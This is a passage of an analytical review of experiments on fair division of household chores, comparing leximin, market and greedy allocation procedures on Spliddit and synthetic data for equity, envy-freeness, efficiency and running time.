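Fewer than 20% of the Spliddit instances, and none of the synthetic ones, had an allocation that was both equitable and Pareto optimal. Leximin finds such an allocation whenever one exists, so the instances where it found none don't have one. Freeman and colleagues report the same figures for all equitable allocations, Pareto optimal or not, which is unlikely to be right for the synthetic data. Each synthetic instance has about 95 trillion allocations, and a rough calculation suggests that several thousand of them give all five agents exactly the same cost. Nearly all of these would be very wasteful, and none of the four procedures searches for them.

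On the synthetic data, the greedy rule left room for a Pareto improvement in all 1,000 instances, which shows how little EQX means without efficiency. Assigning the chores at random would give each agent an average burden of 200, and the greedy rule probably does worse because it makes agents take the chores they dislike most. Giving each chore to the agent who minds it least would lower the average to about 132, since the lowest of five agents' burdens for a chore averages about 33.

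Freeman and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that the market algorithm also satisfied DEQ1 and EF1, since it guarantees neither. A plausible explanation for DEQ1 is that the algorithm gives each chore to an agent with the lowest weighted cost for it. When the weights are nearly equal, agent i's costliest chore would cost agent k at least about as much as it costs i. So if removing that chore would bring i's cost down to k's, giving k a copy should usually bring k's cost up to i's.

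The algorithm stops as soon as it reaches EQ1, even if the remaining gap is nearly as large as somebody's heaviest chore. That would explain why it does worse on EQX and DEQX.

### Why leximin seldom failed

Leximin's success with EFX on the synthetic instances is easy to explain. Its costs should be a little above the minimum average of 132, perhaps 140 per agent. If an agent's total cost for all the chores is 1,000 and her own bundle costs her 140, the other four would cost her 860, or 215 each on average. She would envy another agent only if that agent's bundle would cost her less than 140, which is far below this average. The same reasoning helps explain the market algorithm's success with EF1, since its allocations are also efficient and fairly equal.

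The equality results need a different explanation, because leximin guarantees only DEQX, not EQX. DEQX still keeps any violation of EQX small when two agents have similar costs for the same chores.

A large gap is also less likely when there are many chores, because no swap in a leximin allocation can bring both agents' costs below the current higher cost. Two agents with four chores each have sixteen possible swaps, and a large gap can remain only if every swap that helps the agent with the higher cost raises the other's cost by at least as much as the gap. With chores P, Q and R, where leximin fails EQ1, there are only two swaps, and neither helps the agent with the higher cost.

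Many Spliddit instances are probably small. *On Hill's Worst-Case Guarantee for Indivisible Bads* (2023) uses a Spliddit dataset of 8,409 instances with 22,530 agents and 42,469 objects, an average of about 2.7 agents and 5 objects per instance. If every instance has at least two agents, at least 32% have exactly two. Leximin always satisfies EFX for two agents with normalised costs, and rounding disturbs normalisation only slightly when there are few chores. A high EFX rate on such data is therefore weak evidence about larger groups. Leximin does not guarantee EQX for two agents, and small instances leave fewer swaps that could narrow a gap.

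Freeman and colleagues give one success rate per dataset, without separating instances by size. They also count a narrow failure the same as a wide one. If leximin fails EQX in 15% of instances, those failures could be gaps that are slightly too large, or cases like the one where one agent does a hundred small chores and another does a single easy one.

### Running times

Leximin took about 140 seconds on average for a synthetic instance, so running it on all 1,000 instances one after another would take about 39 hours. The greedy rule took less than one second on average. The market algorithm's time was between the two, but Freeman and colleagues show it only in a chart. They recommend the market algorithm when leximin takes too long.

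A wait of two or three minutes hardly matters for one household. It matters more for a website with many users, or for a hospital ward with many more people and shifts, because the worst-case running time rises steeply with problem size. Freeman and colleagues do not name the solver or computer they used, so it is hard to estimate how long the same instances would take now. A few instances may also have taken much longer than the average.

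Procaccia and Shah worked with a California school district on a related problem, allocating unused classrooms to charter schools, using a randomised version of leximin. In experiments on real data, the running time of their implementation scaled well. This is somewhat encouraging, but classroom allocation has a different structure from chore division, so the result shows only that leximin can be practical when the implementation suits the problem.

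### The same tests with goods

In 2019, Freeman and colleagues ran similar experiments with goods, also using 1,000 synthetic instances with five agents and twenty items. They compared leximin with a market algorithm and with maximum Nash welfare, which maximises the product of the agents' values.

| | Goods (2019) | Chores (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Spliddit instances used | 914 of 2,212 | 2,613 of 2,889 |
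| Agents per Spliddit instance | 3 to 9 | 2 to 15 |
| Items per Spliddit instance | 3 to 29 | 3 to 1,100 |
| Spliddit instances with an EQ and PO allocation | 1% | Under 20% |
| Leximin allocations that were EQX | All | More than 80% |

Leximin satisfied EQX in every instance with goods. This was guaranteed because Freeman and colleagues kept only instances in which everyone placed a positive value on every good, the condition their theorem requires. With chores, leximin satisfied EQX in most instances, although no theorem guarantees it. It also satisfied EFX in a large fraction of the goods instances, which is not guaranteed either.

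The market algorithm for goods satisfied EQX on 62% of Spliddit instances and 52% of synthetic ones. Maximum Nash welfare satisfied EQ1 on more than 94% of Spliddit instances and 88% of synthetic ones, but did much worse on EQX. Of the efficient procedures, leximin came closest to equal outcomes in both studies.

Exactly equal allocations were more common with chores than with goods, perhaps because of how Spliddit collected the data. Users dividing goods spread 1,000 points over a few items, whereas the costs given by users dividing chores added up to about 100 and often covered several copies of the same task. Small whole numbers and repeated chores make exact ties more likely.

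### How far the evidence reaches

Freeman and colleagues conclude that leximin is the best algorithm known for dividing indivisible chores once. Their experiments support that conclusion for the four procedures tested and for people with fairly similar costs. The synthetic data use one distribution, one group size and one number of chores. Instances with a few very heavy chores, or with groups of specialists who each find different work easy, would be a harder test, since leximin's known failures occur in such instances.

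No later experiment seems to have tested leximin on chores. *Fully Distributed Tâtonnement for Chores Markets* (2026) tests how quickly a price-adjustment method approaches a market equilibrium. It uses 670 task-division instances from Spliddit, with 2 to 6 agents and 2 to 37 tasks. *On Hill's Worst-Case Guarantee for Indivisible Bads* compares two measures of an individual's fair share.

Replicating the experiments is possible but inconvenient because the Spliddit data were not public. Freeman and colleagues obtained them from members of the Spliddit team, and *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025) still relied on a private copy of the site's goods data. Other researchers could generate new synthetic instances from the published settings.

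There is also little evidence about whether people would accept leximin allocations. Lee and Baykal had 55 people use Spliddit to divide rent, chores, snacks or credit for a game. Of these, 30% thought the outcome was less than fair for themselves, and 36% thought it was less than fair for the group. Only 11 of them divided chores, and those chores were hypothetical. In a second experiment, groups divided real kitchen chores either through Spliddit or by discussion, and people rated the divisions reached by discussion as fairer. Both experiments used Spliddit's algorithms, so they did not test leximin.

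Some of the participants' complaints would also apply to leximin. They said that it was easy to make mistakes when turning preferences into numbers, and that the algorithms ignored altruism. All the success rates for the Spliddit data depend on the costs that users entered. If a user entered 2 when 3 was more accurate, an allocation could pass every test and still leave her with more than she thinks is fair.
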